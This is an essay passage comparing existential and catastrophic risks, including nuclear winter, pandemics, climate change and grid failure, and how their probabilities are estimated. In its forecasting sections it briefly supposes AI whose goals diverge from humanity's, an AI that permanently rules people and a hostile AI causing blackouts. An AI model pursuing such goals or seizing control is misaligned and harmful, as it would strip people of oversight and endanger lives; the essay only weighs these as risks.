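In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the 100-weapon war between India and Pakistan. Their paper, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, models the fireballs, the spread of the fires and the rise of the smoke. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million in earlier studies, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain and snow soon remove it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

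When they instead started the climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot already in the upper air, the simulated climate cooled about as much as in the earlier studies. The two sides therefore largely agree about the effects of soot in the upper air but disagree about how it would get there.

*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes much of the disagreement to the kind of fire each group expects. In a firestorm, many fires merge, draw in air from all sides and send up one large column of smoke. If there is less to burn, the wind may push a line of fire across the city, and the smoke stays lower. Alan Robock, a co-author of the famine study, and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel, had too much wind, covered too short a period and ignored the heat that clouds release. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*,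 the Los Alamos group answered with new simulations using a range of fuel loads and said that its winds were too light to prevent a firestorm. It accepted that the modelling of clouds needed more work.

As smoky air rises it cools, and any water vapour in it condenses into cloud, releasing heat that pushes the air higher. Tarshish and Romps (2022), in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, calculated that a completely dry plume would have to be at least 60°C warmer than the surrounding air, near the bottom of its climb, to reach the stratosphere. In their simulations, dry plumes fell short of this by about a factor of two, while moist ones could reach the stratosphere. A simulation that leaves out the heat from condensation, such as the one from Los Alamos, is therefore weak evidence that soot would stay low. But moisture also makes rain, which could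 wash out some of the soot on the way up, and nobody knows how much.

Congress asked for an independent review, which a National Academies committee published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee didn't judge which side is right. It did no modelling of its own, and its instructions excluded radioactive fallout. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how societies would respond. Modern cities contain different materials from the ones that burned in the Second World War, and researchers have poor data on how much of a modern city would burn, particularly after blasts had reduced it to rubble.

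The committee also wants researchers to model more realistic wars and, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, to concentrate less on extreme cases. Its large scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the 4,400 in the 150 million tonne case, and it thinks countries would more likely use about half their arsenals than all of them. This makes 150 million tonnes look like an upper estimate, but 500 weapons would still be enough to kill 2.5 billion people if Xia and colleagues are right about the soot.

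Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories mostly don't. He suspects that the laboratories' interests have influenced their judgement, since a nuclear winter would make even a successful first strike suicidal. He may be right, but many of the civilian scientists openly want disarmament, and neither group's motives are evidence of how high smoke rises. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

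### Could humanity recover from a nuclear war?

Even in the largest war in the famine model, more than a billion people would still have food. Australia does unusually well because it grows a lot of wheat, and the cooling would shrink its wheat harvest only a little or even increase it. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* plans for a nuclear winter in New Zealand with no foreign trade. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

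A permanent collapse is harder to rule out. New Zealand could feed itself, but it imports its petrol and most of its machinery, so its survivors would face the problems that Denkenberger and colleagues describe for a loss of industry. But they would have large advantages over people starting from nothing, including working dams, schools and a government. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which designs diets for a world with 150 million tonnes of soot, treats the survival of industry, energy and trade as a major uncertainty. The soot would mostly be gone after about a decade, so the climate probably wouldn't prevent a recovery.

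### How likely is a nuclear war?

Estimates differ widely. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a 2019 paper on emergency food, cites two quantitative models that put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, estimated in 2008 that a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 had a 0.02% to 0.5% chance each year of starting a world war. These small yearly numbers become very different over a century:

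| Chance per year | Chance of at least one war in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 39% |
| 1% | 63% |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Hellman counted only wars that grow out of a crisis like the one over Cuba, while other models include false alarms, in which a country launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. A war between India and Pakistan would add to these risks. Analysts must also judge how close each past crisis came to war, and they have no good way to check their answers.

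History rules out only the highest estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. If the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been only 2%. The chance would have been 46% at a risk of 1% a year and 93% at 0.1%. The record therefore favours the 0.1% estimate over the 1% estimate only slightly, although the two would call for very different policies.

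Countries have cut their arsenals from more than 70,000 nuclear warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500, according to *Extinction of the human species*, so the largest possible nuclear war is smaller than it was. But the chance of a nuclear war has probably gone up in the past decade. Ross mentions the North Korean crisis of 2017, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and repeated border crises between India and Pakistan, and says that essentially every nuclear state is modernising or enlarging its arsenal.

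### Pandemics that have happened

Pandemics are the only one of these three risks with a long record of mass deaths. At the highest estimate, the 1918 influenza killed a share of humanity equal to about 440 million people today. Some estimates are as low as 17 million deaths, about 1% of humanity at the time, or about 80 million people today. Even the upper estimate of Covid-19 deaths is about 0.25% of the world's population.

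These shares depend on how many people catch the disease and how many of those die:

share of population killed = share infected × share of infected who die

A disease that infected half the world would have to kill 20% of those infected to reach the 10% threshold. Covid-19 killed around 1% or less of the people it infected. Some natural diseases are far deadlier, but the deadliest often don't spread easily. MERS, a relative of Covid-19, has killed about a third of its known patients but has never spread widely. Smallpox spread easily and killed about 30% of those who caught it, so a natural disease could pass the threshold in a population without immunity or vaccines.

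Two fast-moving pandemics, in 1918 and 2020, have each killed around 10 million people or more in the past 108 years. This gives a crude frequency for natural pandemics of a little under 2% a year, or about 17% a decade. This estimate is probably a little high, since the period begins with one of the events, and it leaves out HIV, which has killed more than 40 million people but over several decades. In Fortune (2023), the head of Airfinity, a health-data company, called pandemic preparation an insurance policy for the world. The epidemiologist Paul Hunter thought the public was already much better protected, provided scientists identify the new pathogen. Covid-19 was hard to contain partly because people without symptoms could spread it.

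Human extinction from a natural pandemic is very unlikely, because isolated communities would probably escape. A permanent collapse also seems unlikely, because a pandemic leaves farms, factories and libraries intact. Medieval Europe lost perhaps a third or more of its people to the Black Death, and its towns, kingdoms and universities mostly continued. Modern societies may be less resilient, because they depend on a small number of engineers to keep their water running, while most medieval people lived on farms and did not.

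### Why engineered pandemics are different

The rate of two pandemics in 108 years is useful for predicting the next decade only if the causes stay roughly the same. That is a reasonable assumption for viruses that jump from animals to people, though more travel and contact with wildlife may raise the rate, and better vaccines may reduce the deaths. The past rate is a poor guide to the risk from deliberately made pathogens, because there has never been an engineered pandemic and the tools for making one are new and improving.

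A human attacker could try to make a virus that is both deadly and easy to spread, and release it in several cities at once. Evolution doesn't select viruses for the number of people they kill, so the worst engineered pandemic could be worse than any in the historical record. But few people want to kill most of humanity, and even fewer also have the skill. Laboratory accidents fall somewhere between natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks. They require no intent to kill, and they probably become more likely as more laboratories work with dangerous viruses.

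Experts have to estimate the risk of human-caused epidemics by judgement rather than from a frequency. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

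A fivefold increase is alarming, but 100,000 deaths is a hundredth of the lowest threshold for a global catastrophe and less than a thousandth of the highest. The forecast covers many outbreaks that would be terrible but would not threaten civilisation. Estimating the risk of a global catastrophe would also require knowing how often an epidemic that reached 100,000 deaths would go on to kill hundreds of millions.

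*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives some idea of the size its author had in mind. It estimates that AI help could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%, which would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability gives an average toll:

12,000 ÷ (1% − 0.15%) ≈ 1.4 million deaths per epidemic

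An average of 1.4 million deaths is fewer than Covid-19 caused, though a small share of much larger epidemics could account for most of that average. The eleven reviewers reached similar medians, but all the forecasts were very uncertain. Both studies also depend on how much AI helps people in a laboratory, which the trial with novices did not settle.

*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022, both specialists and people with strong forecasting records thought biological risks were less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause a catastrophe or extinction. The organisers asked about engineered pathogens only in a separate survey, because they worried that a public discussion might help an attacker. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT was released, so its results are weak evidence of how forecasters would judge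 today's AI.

### How much warming to expect

The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C, and the UN's latest annual emissions report projects up to 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, with more after that. If countries fully delivered their pledges and made similar efforts afterwards, warming would fall to 2.6°C, and if they also met their net-zero targets, it would fall to about 2.1°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

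Projected warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C in the 2024 report to 2.8°C in 2025 and has not fallen since. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) notes that changes in method explain some of the drop. Projected warming under countries' pledges has risen from 2.3–2.5°C last year to 2.6°C now. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) attributes the rise to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to higher estimates of past emissions.

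Warming could be much higher than the projected 2.8°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body, considered a path with emissions broadly similar to those expected now. Its best estimate for that path was 2.7°C late this century, with a 90% range from 2.1 to 3.5°C, which leaves roughly a 5% chance of more than 3.5°C. If emissions rise much faster, the best estimate is 3.6°C and the top of the range is 4.6°C. The chance of more than 4°C by 2100 on current policies therefore looks small, perhaps a few per cent, but the risk of such warming grows if governments abandon those policies or if warming continues for another century.

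The worst case for climate change would unfold over decades. Heat and drought might ruin harvests in several major farming regions in the same year, food prices would rise, and people would leave places that had flooded or become too hot. Large changes to ice sheets and frozen ground could add to the damage and would be practically irreversible. In 2014 the World Health Organization estimated about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, or some 5 million in all, from heat, malaria, diarrhoea and childhood undernutrition. The estimate excludes war, mass migration and the collapse of food trade, which might kill hundreds of millions, because nobody knows how to estimate them well.

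Warming alone is very unlikely to cause human extinction this century. Even at 4 or 5°C, large areas nearer the poles would remain habitable, and some cold regions might become easier to farm. A permanent collapse would require societies in the habitable areas to fail too, which is possible but would probably need a war or another disaster.

### The dispute over "Climate Endgame"

*Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues, argues that scientists have done far too little research on catastrophic outcomes of climate change, including societal collapse and human extinction. It points out that recent IPCC reports concentrate on warming below 2°C.

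Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that scientists should study catastrophic climate outcomes but say that research and public debate already give them plenty of attention. They base part of this argument on how often the IPCC's report on climate impacts uses two scenarios with very high emissions. In their reply, Kemp, Xu and colleagues say that counting those scenarios is a poor way to measure the amount of research on catastrophe. This seems right, because a paper that uses very high emissions to predict wheat yields in 2090 doesn't examine whether governments would survive the resulting shortage. Climate scientists could easily have done too much work on unlikely emissions and too little on the social effects of likely ones.

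Kemp and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that more attention to extinction could encourage people to act. *Climate Endgame*, a University of Hamburg blog post, describes an unresolved debate over whether warnings of catastrophe motivate people better than hope does. The usefulness of a warning also has no bearing on how likely the risk is.

The two sides also disagree about probability. Kemp and colleagues describe cascades in which one problem, such as a food shortage, leads to another, such as a war. Pielke, in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, accuses them of a simple mathematical mistake that makes catastrophe look 500 million times as likely as it should. The calculated probability depends heavily on how the steps are connected. Suppose a catastrophe needs six events, each with a 10% chance. The chance of all six is one in a million if they are independent,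 but nearly 10% if the first makes all the others almost certain. Neither assumption is realistic for climate change, and there is little data for estimating where between them the true probability lies.

Many writers treat climate change mainly as a risk factor because of this uncertainty about cascades. A failed monsoon, for example, could make a crisis between India and Pakistan more dangerous, even though it wouldn't end civilisation by itself. Climate change may also push animals into new areas where their viruses can reach people, and it may use up money and food reserves that countries would need in another emergency. A count of direct deaths would miss much of this harm, though treating every war in a warmer world as a climate disaster would exaggerate it.

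### The three risks side by side

In the table, "good" evidence means measurements or well-tested models, "fair" means indirect data or models that experts dispute, and "weak" means mostly judgement.

| Question | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How would the worst case unfold? | Cities burn, soot cools the planet and harvests fail for years. Evidence: good on cooling once soot is high up, fair on whether it gets there | A deadly pathogen spreads faster than people can contain it. Evidence: good for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones | Heat and failed harvests worsen over decades and contribute to conflict. Evidence: good on warming, weak on social collapse |
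| How many could die? | Up to 360 million directly and about 5 billion from famine. Evidence: fair for direct deaths, weak for famine | Up to 100 million in 1918, and possibly billions from an engineered pathogen. Evidence: fair for 1918, weak for engineered pathogens | Millions by mid-century, and possibly hundreds of millions if food trade or peace fails. Evidence: fair for the lower figure, weak for the higher |
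| Is extinction or permanent collapse plausible? | Extinction is unlikely, but permanent collapse is possible. Evidence: weak | Both are very unlikely from natural outbreaks and harder to rule out for engineered ones. Evidence: fair for natural, weak for engineered | Extinction is very unlikely this century, and collapse would probably need another disaster too. Evidence: fair on extinction, weak on collapse |
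| Is the risk rising? | Probably, though arsenals are much smaller than in the 1980s. Evidence: good on arsenals, weak on the chance of war | Probably for engineered outbreaks, unclear for natural ones. Evidence: weak for engineered, fair for natural | Yes, because the world is still warming, though the projection for 2100 is lower than in 2024. Evidence: good |

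## How probabilities are put on unprecedented events

Nobody has seen a nuclear winter, an AI takeover or a year-long blackout across a continent, so nobody can count how often they happen. People who rank these risks usually want a probability for each one anyway. Baum and Barrett (2018) give the main reason in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*: choosing between ways to reduce a risk requires knowing how big it is and how much each action would shrink it. But in an assessment that Congress required, RAND (2024) chose not to focus on probabilities.

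Most probabilities given for existential risks are degrees of belief rather than frequencies. Anyone can check the chance of throwing a six by throwing a die many times, but what happens in one century will not show whether a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe was the right estimate.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard and rated the methods behind them in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. The table gives their ratings of each method's rigour and handling of uncertainty. These ratings are themselves informal expert judgements.

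| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Rigour | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical frequency | How often an event has happened | A yearly rate | Low | Low |
| Extreme-value extrapolation | The sizes of many smaller events | The chance of a much larger one | Low | Low |
| Fault tree | The chance that each part fails, and how the parts combine | The chance that the whole system fails | Medium | Low |
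| Individual judgement | One person's reading of the evidence | A personal probability | Low to medium | Very low |
| Expert survey | Many separate judgements | Usually a median | Medium | Low |
| Weighting forecasters by past accuracy | Judgements and track records | A weighted average | Low to medium | Low |
| Structured discussion | Judgements that experts revise after exchanging reasons | A revised estimate, often with a range | Medium to high | Medium |

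### Counting and extrapolating

Historical frequency works well for estimating the probability of common events, but the record may be too short for rare ones. If an asteroid of a certain size had a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, a century of records would contain no impact 67% of the time, and an analyst relying on such a record would underestimate the risk. Near misses help to correct this. The coronal mass ejection that crossed the Earth's orbit in July 2012 is useful evidence about solar storms even though it missed the Earth.

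Statisticians also have formulas for events that have never happened. One of them is:

yearly probability = 1 ÷ (3 × years without the event)

The formula puts the chance of a global nuclear catastrophe at about 0.4% a year, based on 77 years of nuclear weapons without one. If large electricity grids have existed for roughly a century, it gives a months-long continental blackout a 1 in 300 chance each year, or about 3% a decade. That is higher than the 0.03% to 2% a decade derived from Roodman's storm statistics and some invented chances of severe damage.

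The formula mostly measures how long people have been watching. It would give a kitchen gadget that went on sale last year a 33% yearly chance of ending civilisation, because the gadget has only been observed for one year without doing so. AGI does not exist yet, so the number of years is zero and the formula gives no answer.

Extreme-value extrapolation, which Roodman applied to solar storms, extracts more information from a short record because it also uses the smaller events. Other researchers have fitted similar curves to deaths from influenza and from biological attacks, and their results also depend heavily on the choice of curve. The geophysicist Jeffrey Love compared his own estimate for a Carrington-like storm with Riley's and concluded that the probability lies "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

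Another approach is to multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to a disaster. Two groups used the same simple model of a laboratory accident, in which a researcher catches a modified influenza virus and then spreads it outside. Beard and colleagues report that the two groups' estimates differed by a factor of more than 10 million because they put different numbers into the model.

### Fault trees

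Engineers developed fault trees to work out how a machine or power station might fail. An analyst starts with the failure and works backwards to its causes, joining them with "or" where any one is enough and with "and" where the failure needs all of them.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. A months-long blackout requires mass damage to transformers *and* a shortage of replacements. A solar storm *or* a nuclear pulse could do the damage, with chances of 1% and 0.5% a decade, and the chance of a shortage is 40%. If everything is independent:

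P(damage) = 1 − (0.99 × 0.995) ≈ 1.5%

P(long blackout) = 1.5% × 40% ≈ 0.6%

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a nuclear pulse would probably come during a war that also cut off imports. If the chance of a shortage after a pulse were 90%, the chance of a long blackout would rise to about 0.85%. Bayesian networks can include this dependence by giving each event a probability that depends on the others, and Beard and colleagues rate them above fault trees for both rigour and handling of uncertainty. But they take more skill to build, and as of 2020 nobody had used one to study existential risk directly.

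A fault tree is useful because it shows which failures to prevent. In this example, stockpiling transformers would reduce the risk from both causes. A fault tree would be much less useful for an AI takeover, because nobody has a tested list of what would have to fail.

### Asking people

In the review, 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion. Opinion has some value, and a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few people who have published estimates of existential risk mention having had this training.

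Surveys replace one person's opinion with many, in the hope that the errors cancel out. They cancel only if people make them independently, and researchers in a small field read the same papers and meet at the same conferences. Surveys also have an awkward mathematical property. Suppose three experts give these answers:

| Expert | Chance that AGI arrives | Chance of extinction if it does | Both together |
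|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The median of the last column is 9%, but multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives 25%. A survey can therefore produce quite different headline figures depending on which question the organisers ask.

Talking to experts can improve their answers. When David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that would kill a billion people, they tended to reject the idea. He then asked them for a fundamental reason it could not happen and had them think through what such a disease would be like. By the end only one still called it impossible, and that expert now argued that public health services would always stop the disease in time. None wanted Manheim to quote them, because they thought discussing such extreme events could harm their reputations.

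The Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, makes this kind of exchange more systematic. Experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons, and answer again. Beard and colleagues want researchers to use such methods more, especially for AI. The drawback is that experts may move toward the group's answer because they dislike standing out.

Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, are another possible source of estimates. Organisers identify them with the Brier score:

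score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Scores like these can separate good forecasters from bad ones over hundreds of ordinary questions, but they are almost useless for rare catastrophes. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 3% chance, another gives it 0.4%, and it doesn't happen, they score 0.0009 and 0.000016, a difference too small to notice among their other scores. Superforecasters were also much less accurate on questions more than 12 months ahead, so their record only modestly supports their forecasts for 2100.

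### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Humans have lived through a great many asteroids, eruptions and plagues. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use this fact to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including ones nobody has thought of. They assume a constant yearly risk μ, so that the chance of surviving for t years is:

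P(survival) = e^(−μt)

If the risk of human extinction had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of humanity lasting 200,000 years would have been roughly one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been about 10%, which makes that a reasonable but less certain upper limit. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers this second limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century.

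One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If most intelligent species died out early, the survivors would look back on a long history and might wrongly conclude that they had been safe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the risk had been very high, the survivors would mostly be species that developed science quickly, so they would look back on a short history. In their simplest model of this bias, the limits change by less than a factor of two. The bias is severe only if science could hardly ever appear early. They doubt this, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in Africa 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

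Other evidence is consistent with the limits. Typical extinction rates for mammal species are below them, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen as often as once every 17,000 years, but humanity survived the Toba eruption.

Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that it settles how dangerous natural hazards are today, because human societies have changed even though the hazards have stayed much the same. A disease that once killed off an isolated band of hunters and left no archaeological trace could now spread by air travel. The long record also concerns extinction, whereas a natural disaster might instead cause the collapse of civilisation, which has existed for only about 10,000 years and in its modern form for far less.

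Solar storms are the clearest example. The studies that Baum cites estimate that a storm of Carrington strength occurs once every 100 to 500 years, so humanity has probably lived through between 400 and 2,000 of them. Nearly all did no harm, because there was nothing for them to damage. This history is excellent evidence that the storms don't kill people directly, but it doesn't show what happens when one hits a grid. The record relevant to that question begins with the first power networks, little more than a century ago.

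The survival record is still some evidence against the claim that losing electricity would cause extinction, since people lived without it for nearly all of those 200,000 years. Baum imagines a future population with no subsistence farmers, which might die out after a collapse that its ancestors would have survived. Today's population still includes a great many small farmers, so his scenario doesn't yet describe the world well.

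How much the objection matters depends on how bad a collapse would be compared with extinction. Baum expresses this as a weight:

weight of a catastrophe = expected future value it destroys ÷ expected future value that extinction destroys

Someone who expects survivors to rebuild within a few centuries would give a collapse a weight near zero and could rely on the survival record for most of what matters, but a weight of 0.5 would make it necessary to study each hazard directly. Baum doesn't choose a weight. He also doesn't estimate the probability that a solar storm would cause a collapse, and says that existing research doesn't suggest it would, although nobody has studied the possibility explicitly. His objection therefore removes a reason for complacency about solar storms but doesn't show that the risk is high.

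Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already conceded part of this point by saying that their limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. The record of human survival can still be used to test claims about a modern risk. For example, anyone who thinks a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that modern life has multiplied the danger by between 14 and 870. The record provides no such test for AI, which our ancestors never faced.

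### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) contains the best-known set of estimates covering many risks at once. They are his own judgements of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years.

| Cause | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
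| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI whose goals diverge from humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

The figure for asteroids, volcanoes and stars is close to the survival limit of 1 in 8,700, which Ord helped to calculate. The other figures are much harder to trace to data. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020), the climate figure is for warming much more severe than many people expect.

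Ord's total depends heavily on his estimate for AI. If the risks are independent, removing AI from the table cuts the total from about 1 in 6 to about 1 in 11, while removing nuclear war and climate change would hardly alter it. A reader who thinks Ord is wrong about AI by a factor of ten therefore disagrees with him about much of the total risk.

Ord asks readers to treat his numbers as a guide to the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post, quotes this caveat but raises the concern that people may anchor on the figures anyway. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. Ord's total looks similar to the 19% chance of extinction by 2100 from an informal survey at an Oxford conference in 2008. This is weak confirmation, because the survey came from the Future of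 Humanity Institute, where Ord later worked on his book, and many of the same arguments probably influenced both.

About four years after the book appeared, Ord reassessed four of the risks in *The Precipice Revisited*. He judges that the risk from climate change has fallen, because emissions look likely to be lower and scientists have narrowed the range of possible warming. He thinks the nuclear risk has risen with international tension and the threat of a new arms race. For pandemics and AI, he sees some changes that raise the risk and others that lower it. He does not update the numbers in the original table.

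### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament to test whether people who disagree about these risks could persuade one another. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, about a dozen each in nuclear and biological risks, and the rest in climate or existential risk in general.

Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed their forecasts in separate groups, joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would be resolved within a few years. They couldn't do that for forecasts about 2100, so on the long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say and for writing persuasive explanations. This gave people a reason to take the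 questions seriously, but someone could predict other participants' answers correctly and still be wrong about the risk.

A catastrophe, for the tournament, meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. These were the median probabilities by 2100, with the experts' answers coming from specialists in each subject:

| Cause | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
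|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| All causes | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

Experts and superforecasters disagree about the order of the risks as well as their size. Experts think AI is the most likely cause of a catastrophe, while superforecasters choose nuclear war, but both groups put AI first for extinction. Participants generally worried less about biology than about nuclear war, but the specialists' median estimate for extinction is higher for engineered pathogens than for nuclear war. The pathogen figures come from the separate survey.

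Some of the difference between Ord's 1 in 10 for AI and the experts' 3% comes from their definitions. If AI permanently ruled eight billion living people, Ord would count that as an existential catastrophe, but it would be neither a catastrophe nor an extinction under the tournament's definitions.

Months of argument did little to bring the experts and superforecasters closer to agreement. The experts may have known something they could not convey, or people who already fear a danger may be more likely to study it. A large minority of the experts, but few of the superforecasters, had attended events run by the effective altruism movement, whose members have worried about AI for many years. Participants could also keep their first answers without penalty, since nobody can check them until 2100.

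In 2025 the institute scored the short-range questions that had been resolved and found no significant difference in overall accuracy between experts and superforecasters. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Both groups had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

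People who did well on the short-range questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than those who did badly, so the results don't show that the more worried group was right about AI. Underestimating how quickly AI improves is a reason to distrust a forecaster's dates, but a weaker reason to distrust their view of whether a very capable AI would kill people, because that view depends on other questions that the scoring did not test.

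### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of people who build AI are larger than the tournament but less careful. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers. According to *Extinction of the human species*, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or something equally bad.

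That is a remarkable thing for researchers to say about their own field, though many of them had probably never tried to estimate the probability before. Being good at training models also doesn't make someone good at predicting wars or what governments will do. The result is better evidence of widespread concern among researchers than of a 10% risk. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, published a newer one in September 2026, but its responses date from December 2024, so neither reflects researchers' views since the attack on Hugging Face.

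### The missing line for grid failure

Grid failure is not listed separately in the 2008 survey, Ord's table or the tournament. The surveys of AI researchers omit it because they are about AI. *Extinction of the human species* mentions the loss of power only as a possible result of other disasters. The estimates that Beard and colleagues collected do cover space weather, and they include the Lloyd's study of the North American grid. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2021 paper, includes a geomagnetic storm alongside a pandemic, rising seas and a very large eruption, and a disaster can meet its definition by causing economic losses of several trillion dollars.

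Nobody asked the forecasters about grid failure, so its absence from the tables does not mean they judged it negligible. Some of the risk is already in the tables under other categories. An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon would normally count as nuclear war, and a blackout caused by a hostile AI would count as AI. Forecasters in the tournament could have included solar storms among natural causes other than disease, a category that even the experts put below 0.1%. The tournament's 10% threshold would exclude most blackouts anyway.

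The only figures available for grid failure come from multiplying storm frequencies by the chances of severe damage, while those for AI come from opinion. They also describe different outcomes. The estimates for a months-long continental blackout range from 0.03% to 2% a decade, which becomes 0.3% to 18% over a century. Ord's 10% for AI is the probability of a permanent loss of humanity's future, so the 18% figure for a blackout does not show that grid failure is the greater danger.

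Comparing them requires an estimate of the chance that such a blackout leads to a permanent global collapse. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, an invented figure, the existential risk from grid failure would be between about 1 in 330,000 and 1 in 5,500 per century. To match Ord's estimate for nuclear war, 1 in 180 such blackouts would have to end in permanent collapse if the high estimate of blackout probability is right, or 1 in 3 if the low estimate is right.

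### Medians, means and the order of a list

Even with an estimate for every risk, the order of the list can depend on how the ranker turns a range into a single number. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the chance of catastrophe A this century is between 1% and 3%, a range with a factor of 3 between its ends. For catastrophe B the range is 0.01% to 10%, a factor of 1,000. Both are invented. If the analyst's uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical when plotted in powers of ten, then:

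median = √(low end × high end)

mean = median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(high end ÷ low end) ÷ 3.29

| | Catastrophe A | Catastrophe B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range | 1% to 3% | 0.01% to 10% |
| Median | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 1.8% | 2.9% |

A is more than five times as likely as B by the median, but B is more likely by the mean. Even with the formula's few probabilities above 100% capped, B's mean is about 2.4%. More than half of that mean comes from the worst 5% of the distribution.

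The mean is the right number for expected loss, because a small chance that the risk is very high adds to the expected number of deaths. But the mean can also rise when the world has not become more dangerous, because an analyst who knew even less about B might widen the range at both ends. The median is less sensitive to wild guesses, but it ignores the small chance of a very high risk that makes B frightening.

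Real surveys show the same effect when respondents disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers directly for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, the median answer was 5% and the mean was about 16%, so a newspaper could accurately report either figure.

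## When one risk causes another

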